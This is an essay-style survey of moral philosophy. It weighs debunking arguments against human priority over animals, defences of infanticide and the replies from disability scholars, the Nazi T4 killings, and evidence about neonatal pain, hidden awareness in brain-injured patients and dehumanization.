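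## Whether the origin of an intuition counts against it

Some defences of human priority rely on how obvious it seems that humans come first. Curtis and Vehmas, for example, think we can be surer of this than of any argument against it. Critics reply that such certainty is worth little if its source would have produced it whether or not humans do come first. Philosophers call this kind of reply a debunking argument.

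### How a debunking argument works

Suppose you learn that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because you took a pill that makes people believe it. You should then suspend judgment until you have checked a history book. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* (2019), uses this example to introduce the argument's two premises and conclusion:

1. A certain process explains the belief.
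2. The process does not track the truth, so it could have produced the belief even if the belief were false.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless something else supports it.

Psychologists can test the first premise. The second is harder to establish for a moral belief, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check the process against. In *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2022), Jaquet accepts evidence that the process has no connection with the truth, as with the octopus whose "predictions" people followed during the 2010 football World Cup, or that it has a record of producing false beliefs, as horoscopes do.

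A successful debunking argument does not show that the belief it targets is false. Jaquet imagines Pam, who comes home from a night out, sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table and then remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. She should stop trusting her eyes, but the mushrooms are no evidence that the kitchen is empty, whereas a reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent would be.

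### Eating meat as the source

Jaquet's first argument starts from the meat paradox, the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. People can ease this conflict by denying that farm animals have much of a mind, but also by deciding that animal interests matter less than human ones.

Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. Meat-eaters reported how often they ate meat, read a short text and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals." In the third study, some participants read an ethical case for vegetarianism and others read a case based on health. In all three studies, the participants whose text drew attention to the harm done to animals agreed more strongly that humans come first. Their ratings averaged between 3.8 and 4.2, compared with 3.6 to 3.8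 for the others (Hill and Bertrand, 2020, *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*).

This is good evidence that discomfort about meat can strengthen the belief. But the first premise requires the discomfort to be the belief's main source, and the comparison groups already scored slightly above the midpoint of 3.5. Jaquet answers that the people in those groups eat meat too, so they always feel some of the same discomfort. He adds that the 81 vegetarians in the studies scored far lower, and that the more often people ate meat, the more they agreed with the statements.

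The correlation with meat-eating was only 0.17, however, which accounts for about 3% of the variation among meat-eaters. The vegetarians' low scores are stronger evidence, but people who already think animals matter a great deal are more likely to give up meat. Jaquet's best reply to this worry is a study by Piazza and Loughnan, who told people about the intelligence of tapirs and pigs. The information affected how much moral standing people gave to tapirs but not to pigs, although the same people agreed in the abstract that intelligence mattered. So eating an animal seems to distort judgments about it, but that doesn't explain why people rank humans above tapirs.

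Hill and Bertrand suggest that people are already speciesist and that discomfort about meat only makes them more so. They imagine a survey in the United States before the Civil War. Slave owners who have read moral arguments against slavery average 5 on a set of racist statements, other slave owners average 4, and people who own no slaves average 2. We would not conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, because the people without slaves were somewhat racist too. Similarly, most Americans never eat dogs but still rank them below humans. To debunk the belief, Jaquet would need to show that its other source is unreliable too.

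This objection seems right. A better test would be to ask randomly chosen meat-eaters to give up meat for several months. If their ranking of animals barely changed, discomfort about eating meat could not be the main support for that ranking.

### Group loyalty as the source

Jaquet's second argument proposes another source of the intuition: tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. People do this even when the groups are meaningless. Billig and Tajfel told participants they were being divided into two groups at random, then asked them to allocate money. The participants preferred to give their own group less if the alternative was giving the other group more. Jaquet thinks people notice which groups are prominent, sort individuals into insiders and outsiders, and then form beliefs that would justify favouring the insiders. The division between humans and animals is among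 the most prominent.

Our treatment of animals fits this pattern, but that does not show that tribalism caused it. The rescue experiments give some evidence that it did, since many participants expected both humans and aliens to put their own species first. But few thought that a rescuer from a third species should put the human first. Group loyalty therefore explains choices about whom to help better than it explains the belief Jaquet wants to debunk, that humans matter more from everyone's standpoint.

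The evidence about children is also a problem for him. Magaña, in *Especismo*, a Spanish-language survey of these arguments, points out that an inborn tribal preference for humans should appear early, yet children put humans first much less than adults do. Children do have a weak preference, which culture might strengthen. Magaña adds that a belief learned from culture can be just as suspect if the culture would have passed it on whether or not it was true.

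For the second premise, Jaquet argues that tribalism evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and cooperate, which it would have done whether or not outsiders really mattered less. He also argues that tribalism has a bad record because it leads people to racist beliefs. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a claim about how tribalism evolved. It assumes that racist beliefs are false, but nearly everyone in this debate agrees. Someone could still say that tribalism is wrong about race but happens to be right about species, though they would need a reason that doesn't itself come from tribalism.

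### Suffering and family

Evolution would also have made our ancestors hate pain, and worry about their children's pain, whether or not pain matters morally. So if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that humans come first, it may equally discredit the belief that suffering matters, which is the basis of the case for moral concern for animals. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, warns that critics who use such arguments against particular moral views have no good way to stop them from discrediting all evaluative beliefs. He adds that the arguments presuppose objective moral truths, since a process can't be faulted for failing to track truths that don't exist. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, likewise describes the version that targets all evaluative beliefs as a challenge to the view that things are valuable whether or not anyone values them.

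Jaquet answers that moral thinking may be an application of general reasoning, which evolved because it gets things right. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that our ancestors had no need to see stars, but eyes that evolved for seeing things on Earth can see stars too. Jaquet's answer is plausible for a principle such as treating like cases alike, but less so for the belief that pain is bad, which looks more like an evolved aversion than a piece of reasoning. A better answer is that anyone in pain can tell from the experience itself that it is bad. But this applies only to one's own pain, and extending it to a pig's pain takes a further argument.

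A critic of speciesism can avoid the difficulty by dropping the appeal to evolution. The belief that suffering matters does not come from a desire to eat meat, and it has no record of producing racism.

Partiality to one's family raises a similar problem. Most parents think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and this belief probably has evolutionary roots too. Jaquet replies that it comes from a separate tendency to help relatives, not from tribalism. But that tendency also evolved, so the reply works only if he relies on tribalism's bad record. He also suggests that beliefs about special duties to family may be unjustified. Many readers will be surer of their duties to their children than of any premise about evolution that casts doubt on those duties, and will reject the premise.

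### Assuming that species is irrelevant

Kahane and Caviola set out what they consider the strongest form of the argument. Its first premise is that intuitions in favour of humans reflect concern for mere species membership and stem from group self-interest, a taste for hierarchy and discomfort about meat. Its second premise is that species and group power are irrelevant to moral status, and that self-interest and discomfort about meat are unlikely to lead people to the truth. The conclusion is that these intuitions lose whatever authority they had.

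The points about self-interest and meat are criticisms of how people came to their view. The claim that species is irrelevant is instead a moral claim about the feature they respond to, and Bernard Williams would deny it. If being human does matter, people who favour a human over an equally clever chimpanzee are responding to the right thing. The rescue experiments therefore undermine that preference only if we also assume that species is morally irrelevant, which is what the two sides disagree about.

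Kagan makes a related complaint about Singer's principle that similar interests deserve equal weight, and Jaquet presents this complaint as a dilemma. If the principle is read strictly, it has counterexamples, since many people think an innocent person's interests count for more than a guilty person's. If it allows for morally relevant differences, it begs the question against anyone who thinks species is one of them.

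Jaquet's own two arguments are less open to this charge, because they criticise the source of the belief and not its content. Kahane and Caviola also do not endorse the strongest form of the argument. They call its first premise "premature and too strong", because many things shape people's intuitions and some of them may be morally relevant. They conclude more cautiously that people would see a considerably smaller gap between humans and animals without a range of biases.

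That is a sensible position, but nobody has measured how much of the gap the biases produce. Jaquet proposes starting with a person's confidence that humans matter more and subtracting what tribalism and discomfort about meat contribute. He thinks the remainder is probably below 50%. Suppose someone is 90% confident, and the two biases contribute 15 and 20 points. The remainder is 55%, so she should still think it more likely than not that humans matter more. If they contribute 25 and 20 points, the remainder is 45%.

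### Defences that do not rest on intuition

Debunking arguments are most damaging to Curtis and Vehmas's case, which depends on how confident people are in their intuitions. In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism*, Jaquet (2023) accepts that a firm common-sense belief can sometimes outweigh a clever argument, but not when people hold it firmly because of a bias.

Other defenders offer reasons. Jaquet says that principles such as Williams's loyalty to the species, or Cohen's appeal to what is typical of a kind, attract people only because they support the intuition that humans come first, so discrediting the intuition discredits them too. This is a psychological claim about philosophers, and Jaquet gives no evidence for it. It also doesn't apply to every defence. The case for protecting all humans as a precaution depends on how officials behave. Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering,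 and compassion*, argues from consequences that a being's status depends on its sentience and on how reliably it will reduce suffering overall. Critics have to answer such arguments directly. An obvious objection to Braus is that a severely impaired person may be no better able than a pig to reduce anyone's suffering.

### One case, step by step

Suppose Anna eats pork most days and thinks a person's pain matters more than equal pain in a pig. The table shows how a critic might argue from her eating habits to moral equality.

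| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna believes that a person's pain matters more than a pig's equal pain. | Empirical |
| 2 | She believes this mainly because it lets her eat pork with a clear conscience. | Empirical |
| 3 | Her wish for a clear conscience has no connection with how much a pig's pain really matters. | Moral, but hard to deny |
| 4 | A belief with such a source is unjustified unless something else supports it. | About justification |
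| 5 | Nothing else supports it. | Partly moral, since it means rejecting arguments like Williams's |
| 6 | So Anna should suspend judgment. | About justification |
| 7 | Merely biological differences, such as skin colour, sex and species, do not affect how much pain matters. | Moral |
| 8 | So the pig's pain matters as much as the person's. | Moral |

Psychologists can test only steps 1 and 2. At step 6 Anna is in the same position as Pam, who has lost her reason to believe in the kangaroo but has not learned that the kitchen is empty. Jaquet reaches step 8 by arguing that once the belief in human priority is discounted, the belief in step 7 wins "by forfeit".

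That works against Anna if she already accepts step 7 for skin colour and sex, and treats species as an exception only because of her intuition. It doesn't work against someone like Williams, who objects to racism because of its lies and violence. He never accepted a general rule about biological differences, so he isn't asking for an exception to it.

### What experiments can change

Experiments can show that philosophers are wrong about what most people think. The sacrifice dilemmas, for example, showed that common sense is not simply utilitarian about animals, contrary to what some philosophers had thought.

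Experiments can also correct people's accounts of their own reasons. Someone may say that she ranks humans first because they can reason, but then save a human before a cleverer chimpanzee. She has to give up her reason, change her choice, or find another difference between the human and the chimpanzee. This use of experiments is more secure than debunking because it only holds her to a standard she chose herself, without assuming that species is irrelevant.

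No experiment can show whether being human matters morally. If everyone put humans first because they were human, Singer would call this prejudice and Williams would call it reasonable, without either misreading the data.

The search for biases has also been one-sided. Magaña notes that the psychologists who study speciesism tend to be critical of it, so they may have overlooked biases among its opponents. For example, Hill and Bertrand suggest that vegetarians may exaggerate how much animals matter because they have put effort into the cause. Researchers could test this as Jaquet and Cova tested meat-eaters, by reminding some vegetarians of what they have given up and seeing whether they then rank animals higher.

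## Humans classed as non-persons

Some humans lack whichever mental capacity philosophers use in place of species to decide moral status. The table shows whether members of six groups of humans themselves meet each of three criteria of moral status, regardless of what is normal for their kind.

| Group | Self-awareness or reason | Sentience | Species membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn babies | No | Yes | Yes |
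| People with profound cognitive disability | Some do not; often uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| People with advanced dementia | Often no longer | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently unconscious patients | No longer | No longer | Yes |
| Infants with anencephaly | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Early embryos | No | No | Disputed |

A test of self-awareness or reason leaves out far more people than a test of sentience does. About 130 million babies are born each year, and nearly all of them can feel pain long before they have any idea of themselves. A test of sentience still leaves out patients who have permanently lost consciousness, and probably infants with anencephaly, though a few scientists think that a brainstem alone may support simple feelings.

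Early embryos fail both tests, and some philosophers welcome that result. According to *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential*, the philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks moral standing begins when a fetus becomes sentient, because only then does a being exist that has a future to lose. He therefore classes early abortion with contraception and late abortion with infanticide. A species criterion may not include early embryos either, since Williams denied that a fertilised egg is already a human being.

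Someone who lacks self-awareness may still have some protection. *Debate*, an article on whether parents may refuse resuscitation for extremely premature babies, bases different protections on sentience and self-awareness. Every sentient being has an interest in not suffering, so nobody should put a baby through painful procedures without good reason. But only a being that can conceive of its own future has the interest in living that makes killing it wrong. On this view, a newborn has a claim to pain relief but no right to life.

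### Why some philosophers deny newborns a right to life

Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, gave the argument that later defences of infanticide have mostly built on. He uses "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life, and asks what a being must be like to have that right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You have a right to something only if you are capable of wanting it. If you do want it, others have a duty not to deprive you of it, unless a stronger reason overrides that duty.
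2. The right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. Nobody can want something without having the concepts needed to understand it.
4. So a being with no concept of itself as a lasting subject of experiences cannot want to go on existing, and has no right to life.

Tooley supports the second step by imagining that someone reprograms an adult's brain, replacing all her memories, beliefs and character. The body survives, but we would say that a person's right to life had been violated. He also makes exceptions to the first step. People who are asleep, severely depressed or indoctrinated keep a right if they would otherwise want what it protects. They have the necessary concepts, which he thinks a newborn lacks.

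The argument explains why most people think that killing an adult human is worse than torturing her for an hour, but torturing a newborn kitten is far worse than killing it. A kitten can want a sensation to stop without having a concept of self, so it can have a right not to be tortured but no right to life. Tooley suggested permitting infanticide for a period such as a week after birth, until psychologists found out when babies acquire a concept of self. He was more troubled by the killing of adult animals, which may already have that concept. If they do, he wrote, "we are in fact murdering innocent persons."

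The first step of Tooley's argument is the weakest. A small child seems to have a right to an estate that her grandfather left her, although she doesn't know what an estate is. Tooley answers in a footnote that she will acquire the right when she matures and that nobody else has it in the meantime. But losing something can be bad for a being that has no concept of it, as a vitamin deficiency is bad for a baby. If rights protect interests as well as possible desires, the decades of good life that a newborn loses by dying could ground a right to life.

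A critic might also appeal to what the newborn will become. Tooley replies with another thought experiment about kittens, in which a chemical makes them grow into cats with human minds. He argues that it would not be seriously wrong to kill an ordinary kitten instead of injecting it. He then claims that, when the motive is the same and little effort is needed, failing to start a process is morally no different from stopping it before it has produced anything that matters. So it would not be seriously wrong to kill a kitten that had been injected by accident, although that kitten has the same potential as a human baby. The argument depends on the claim about starting and stopping, which is already rejected by anyone who thinks that destroying an embryo is worse than declining to conceive one.

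In *Practical Ethics*, Singer reaches a similar conclusion by considering the reasons for thinking it especially wrong to kill a person, in a passage quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014). He argues that a policy of killing newborns cannot frighten its potential victims, because anyone old enough to understand it is too old to be in danger. He adds that a newborn has no desire to go on living, no idea of itself as a continuing subject and no autonomous choices for others to respect. He concludes that, leaving aside the parents' attitudes, the principles that apply to killing a sentient animal that is not self-conscious must also apply to killing a baby.

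Singer's practical proposal is narrower than this conclusion. In answers to common questions, which Progress Pond reposted, he says that killing a newborn is almost always a terrible thing to do, mostly because of the wrong to its parents. He says that killing a healthy baby whose parents don't want it would also be wrong, because other couples would gladly raise it. But when parents and doctors have decided that a severely disabled baby should die, he thinks they should be able to end its life quickly. Withdrawing treatment can leave a baby to die slowly of dehydration or infection. *Bioethicist Peter Singer doubles down infanticide*, from the American anti-abortion group Live Action, quotes him defending this view in a later interview.

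People with dementia fare better on Singer's account because they once had a sense of the future, and he would follow what they would have wanted. People who have had a profound cognitive disability since birth have no earlier wishes to follow, so this safeguard doesn't protect them, though they may need it most.

Giubilini and Minerva (2012), in *After-birth abortion*, argued that killing a newborn should be permissible wherever abortion is, even if the baby is healthy. They define a person as an individual who can attribute at least some basic value to her own existence, so that losing it is a loss to her. By that definition, many animals and many people with cognitive disabilities are persons, but newborns are not. They accept that a person can be harmed without knowing it, as when a thief steals her winning lottery ticket before she has checked it, but say she must at least be able to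 value the situation she would otherwise have been in. On their view, a newborn has no aims that death could frustrate, and someone who never becomes a person cannot be harmed by not becoming one.

Giubilini and Minerva conclude that the interests of actual people should prevail, including those of parents, siblings and a society that pays for care. They accept that newborns have a right not to suffer pain. They consider adoption as an alternative, but say that some mothers who give up a baby grieve for years and keep hoping for its return. If adoption would damage the mother, they think killing the baby should be an option. They set no age limit for cases without a medical reason, and leave that question to neurologists and psychologists.

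*The Moral Insignificance of Self-consciousness* calls their empirical claim that newborns have no aims strikingly unsupported, given what scientists know about how newborns look and learn. Rini (2013), in *Of course the baby should live*, objects that their paper runs together two arguments. One relies on the equal status of fetus and newborn, and the other denies personhood to infants whatever we think about fetuses. The first could just as easily lead someone to oppose abortion as to accept infanticide. Apart from any question of status, a pregnant woman can end her pregnancy only by ending the fetus's life, at least before it can survive outside her, whereas she can hand a newborn to someone else. Many defenders of abortion rely on her right to control her own body, and that right gives her no claim to have the baby killed.

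Minerva later said that the argument was purely hypothetical, according to *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*. On that reading, it shows only what follows if abortion is permissible for social reasons and newborns have the same status as fetuses. But people who find the conclusion appalling still have to answer McMahan (2013), who argues in *Infanticide and moral consistency* that an absolute ban on infanticide is hard to reconcile with widely shared beliefs about abortion and the killing of animals. The sentience criterion doesn't remove this difficulty, because it protects babies from pain but doesn't fully explain what makes death bad, as the case of the pig and the orphaned infant showed.

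### The objection from disability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doubts about the moral status of people with cognitive disabilities as "philosophical blowback" from the debates about animals and abortion. People who live with disabilities or with disabled relatives have objected to the conclusions, the factual claims behind them, and the comparison with animals.

Harriet McBryde Johnson, a South Carolina lawyer and disability-rights activist who had a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer at Princeton in 2002. In *Unspeakable Conversations*, Johnson (2003) writes that Singer would have given her parents the option of killing the baby she once was, and that he thinks she should not feel threatened by that. She denied that disability predicts how good a life will be. When Singer asked whether it would be strange to keep caring for someone who would certainly never regain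 consciousness, she answered that such care could be beautiful if people did it well.

In the interview *Twenty Questions*, Singer says that Johnson had "a rich and full life" and recalls good discussions with her. But Booth reports in *What I Learned About Disability and Infanticide from Peter Singer* that he thinks disability, unlike race or sex, brings suffering of its own, and that he points out that nobody finds it prejudiced to discourage heavy drinking in pregnancy. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that disability is never a disadvantage, but it doesn't address the objection that outsiders overestimate the disadvantage. Studies have repeatedly found that disabled people rate their own lives higher than others expect, and parents who must decide within days of a birth have only the outsiders' estimate to go on.

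Singer has made such a misjudgment himself. In a 1994 book he wrote that parents could not expect a child with Down syndrome to appreciate science fiction, learn a foreign language or chat about the latest Woody Allen film. The literary scholar Michael Bérubé answered by describing his son Jamie in a talk that appears in Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008). Jamie, who has Down syndrome, loved *Star Wars*, asked questions about innocence and guilt after reading Harry Potter, and could order goat's cheese in French. Bérubé recounts in *More on Peter Singer and Jamie Bérubé* (2008) that Singer later came across the criticism and emailed him.

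At a 2008 conference on cognitive disability, Singer said that people with Down syndrome were not at all the group he was talking about (transcript in the University of Oregon's *Peter Singer on parental rights, cognitive disability, and Ashley X*). But Giubilini and Minerva use Down syndrome as an example. They estimate that between 2005 and 2009 about 1,700 European babies with the condition were born to parents who had not known before the birth. They grant that people with Down syndrome are often happy, and base their argument on the burden on the family and society.

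Kittay, whose disabled daughter Sesha cannot speak, rejects the search for any qualifying capacity. In her 2017 address, according to the Blog of the APA, she criticised Locke and Kant as well as the utilitarians for theories that leave her daughter out. She and her husband Jeffrey have written that intellectual capacity is a false idol, and that neither a philosopher nor a parent knows for sure what a child like Sesha knows.

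The philosopher Licia Carlson objects to how other philosophers compare intellectually disabled people with animals. She argues in *Mindful Subjects* that they treat "the severely retarded" as a natural category, although institutions have redrawn its boundaries many times. In her view, the case against speciesism itself relies on a kind of discrimination against the people it uses as examples. In *The Faces of Intellectual Disability* (2009), she proposes ending these comparisons as a first step.

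Carlson also describes a double bind for families in a talk transcribed in the University of Oregon's *Licia Carlson on moral authority*. Philosophers may dismiss a mother's arguments because she loves her child, yet also say that the child matters only because somebody loves the child. Carlson is right that an argument is no worse for coming from a parent, and parents often know best what their child can do, but a mother's love is not evidence about the moral status of a child whom nobody loves.

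Singer replies to these critics that he compares humans with animals to raise the status of animals. In an exchange with Kittay and the philosopher Alice Crary, he pointed to the suffering that humans inflict on a trillion or more vertebrates a year, but conceded that his views "may operate to the disadvantage of cognitively disabled humans." In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), he also argues that we should replace the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers animals too. Equal pain would still count equally under this view, but some humans would rank lower than they ordinarily do where killing is concerned.

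Some of his critics also want a higher standing for animals. Brison (2021), in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, argues that attaching less value to disabled people doesn't achieve it. Crary, a vegan, denies that the standing of humans or animals depends on any capacity. She thinks we see that they matter by attending to their lives with care and imagination. Her view is appealing because it includes everyone. But people who attend closely to the same animal can reach opposite convictions, and the view offers little help when two beings' interests conflict.

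Crary also thinks that good intentions do not make the comparison harmless, because of how others have used it. Kittay similarly says that when someone asks how a despised group of people differs from pigs, it hardly helps that he is fond of pigs. Sunaura Taylor, a disability scholar whom other children compared to animals when she was young, has instead tried to reclaim the comparison, because she thinks contempt for animals and contempt for disabled people reinforce each other.

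### "Life unworthy of life"

The history Crary has in mind includes a short German book of 1920, *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*, by the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche. Binding proposed letting a lawyer and two doctors authorise the killing of three groups: dying people who asked for it, unconscious patients who would wake only to misery, and "incurable idiots", who he thought had no will either to live or to die. He insisted on respecting anyone's will to live, however sick or useless the person.

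Hoche called the last group "mentally dead". He wrote that they lacked self-awareness and so could make no inner claim to life, and that their mental level was otherwise found far down the animal kingdom. He also calculated what their care cost the nation. His inference from a lack of self-awareness to the lack of a claim to life is uncomfortably close to Tooley's. But Hoche also ranked patients by their worth to the state, and Tooley took the likeness to animals as a reason to worry about how we treat animals.

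In October 1939 Hitler signed a note, backdated to the start of the war, empowering selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients. Officials ran the programme from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, so historians call it T4. Asylums filled in a form on each patient's diagnosis, length of stay, race and ability to work. Medical assessors then marked people for death, usually without seeing them. By August 1941 the staff had gassed 70,273 people at six killing centres, according to the programme's own statistics.

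Hitler stopped the gassings that month, after protests that included a sermon by Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster. Doctors and nurses kept killing patients by starvation and drug overdose until the end of the war, and a separate programme killed thousands of disabled children. Crary puts the number of murdered psychiatric patients at 200,000, and some estimates that include the occupied countries reach 300,000. Men who had worked for T4 later helped build and run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

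The killers did not test for self-awareness. Many victims had schizophrenia or epilepsy, and some understood where the buses were taking them. The forms made fitness for work a central question, and the programme killed Jewish patients whatever their condition. The killers also ignored Binding's safeguard about the will to live. Singer has argued that the Nazis cared about the purity and strength of the nation, not the interests of the patients, so their crimes are no objection to a policy that begins with those interests. He is right about the motives, and a criterion doesn't become false because murderers have used something like it. But Binding did not intend what happened either. The history is good evidence that officials can extend a category of less protected lives to people its inventors meant to exclude, especially when doing so saves the state money. This warning is relevant to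 Giubilini and Minerva, who count the cost to the state among the reasons for killing a newborn.

Being human did not save the victims. Their doctors knew they were human, and the German law against murder remained in force throughout, since Hitler never issued a public law permitting the killings. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for disabled wards, protested that the killings were illegal. The justice minister told him that a man who could not accept the Führer's will as a source of law could not remain a judge, and Kreyssig left the bench. Galen had reported the killings to prosecutors as murder. Because the law against murder covered every human, both men could say exactly what crime was being committed, but the law could not stop the killings while those in power ignored it.

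### Mistakes about who can feel

Well-meaning doctors have also been badly wrong about other people's minds. In 1985 surgeons in Washington, D.C., operated on Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby, after giving him a paralysing drug but nothing to relieve pain. His mother found out only after his death. Such operations were common into the 1980s. Some doctors believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for real pain, and others feared that anaesthetics would kill such fragile patients.

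Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested the practice in a small randomised trial published in 1987. Premature babies having heart surgery received a light anaesthetic with or without the strong painkiller fentanyl. The babies who got no fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. In the same year the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to give newborns pain relief during surgery. Brain imaging has since supported the change. When Goksan and colleagues (2015) gave babies a few days old a mildly painful poke, 18 of the 20 brain regions that respond to pain in adults were active.

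Everyone agreed that Jeffrey Lawson was human, and nobody needed a theory of moral status to think that hurting him for no reason would be wrong, but his doctors needed to know that he could feel. We can know from someone's species that we should protect them without knowing what would harm them. Basing protection on sentience doesn't help either if others fail to recognise that a being can feel.

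Adults who cannot respond are in a similar position. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a young woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity in a scanner resembled that of healthy volunteers who did the same. Bodien and colleagues (2024) gave similar tests to 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. They asked patients to imagine an action, such as swimming or opening and closing a hand, starting and stopping repeatedly on command for several minutes, and looked for matching changes in scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

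| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands in brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| None that anyone could see | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The first row shows that a quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow any instruction could do so with their minds. The second row checks the test on 112 patients who could follow commands. It missed 69 of them, probably because the task is tiring and hard for an injured brain, so the true share of patients with hidden awareness may be well above a quarter. But the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state have hidden awareness, because the patients came from specialist centres and were not a random sample, and some of those in the first row showed limited signs of consciousness at the bedside, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

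Later findings suggest cheaper ways to find such patients. In 2025, a Columbia University group reported on overnight brain recordings from 226 recently injured patients. Those with normal sleep spindles, which are bursts of brain activity, more often showed hidden responses later and more often recovered consciousness. Another American team used a camera and software to track tiny facial movements after spoken commands, and detected responses several days before doctors did.

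A patient who can follow an instruction for minutes at a time has language, memory and attention, so she probably passes even the test of self-awareness. The table at the start of this section gives permanently unconscious patients their own row, but doctors cannot yet say with certainty who belongs in it. This uncertainty is a strong reason to give pain relief to any patient who might feel, and to test for awareness before withdrawing treatment on the grounds that a patient has none. It gives no reason for moral concern about a patient who really has lost consciousness for good, and it does not show that every patient with hidden awareness would want to be kept alive.

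### Seeing people as less than human

Participants in *More Dead Than Dead* (Gray, Knickman and Wegner, 2011) read about a man who, after a car accident, had recovered, died or entered a persistent vegetative state. They attributed less mind to the vegetative patient than to the dead man. In a second experiment, this difference came from participants' beliefs about an afterlife and their tendency to think of the patient as a mere body, and it disappeared when the story drew attention to the dead man's corpse. In a third experiment, participants thought being in a vegetative state would be worse for themselves or their mother than dying.

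Kahane and Caviola's participants, by contrast, judged it more wrong to sacrifice permanently unconscious patients than puppies. So people can think that a patient has almost no mind and still refuse to sacrifice her to save others. Denying that someone has a mind can make it easier to deny her moral status, but it is not the same thing.

Psychologists use the word dehumanization for seeing or treating people as less than human. In an influential account by the psychologist Nick Haslam, people can liken others to animals by denying them reason and self-control, or to machines by denying them warmth and emotion. Costello and Hodson (2010) suspected that likening people to animals depends on how far below humans one places animals. In their first study, Canadian students who saw a wider gap between humans and animals also tended to see immigrants as less human, and students who saw immigrants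 as less human were more prejudiced.

They then gave other students short essays. An essay arguing that animals are like humans led readers to see immigrants as more human and reduced their prejudice, even among students who favoured hierarchy, but an essay arguing that humans are like animals did not. This helps Singer, since it suggests that raising the status of animals can also benefit despised humans. It also gives Carlson and Kittay some support, because the effect depended on whether humans or animals were the standard of comparison. Telling people that pigs have feelings like ours may therefore do good, even if telling them that some humans resemble pigs does not. However, the study only measured students' views of immigrants, and nobody has shown the same effect for disabled people. Caviola and colleagues found no link between speciesism and negative attitudes towards disabled people.

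The British psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanization explains as much as its theorists claim. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), she observes that people compare friends and lovers to animals, not only enemies. Propagandists also accuse their targets of things that only humans can do, such as treason, greed and conspiracy. And being human doesn't guarantee decent treatment, since people can recognise others as fully human and hate them for it. Experiments by Enock, Over and colleagues in the same year support her. Earlier researchers had found that people attribute fewer distinctively human traits to other groups. But when the experiments included unpleasant human traits, such as arrogance and spite, people attributed more of those to groups they disliked, so the pattern looks like ordinary dislike rather than dehumanization.

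Vaes, Paladino and Haslam replied that dehumanization comes in degrees and does not require anyone to mistake a person for an animal. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a mild denial of humanity can look much like a low opinion. A study of Nazi propaganda by Landry and colleagues (2022) found that propagandists credited Jews with less and less capacity for feeling in the years before the mass murder began, and with more capacity to plan and intend harm once it was under way. Neither side's simplest account predicts this pattern. The changes gave readers less reason to pity Jews and more reason to fear them, and a reader could accept both without doubting that Jews were members of the human species.
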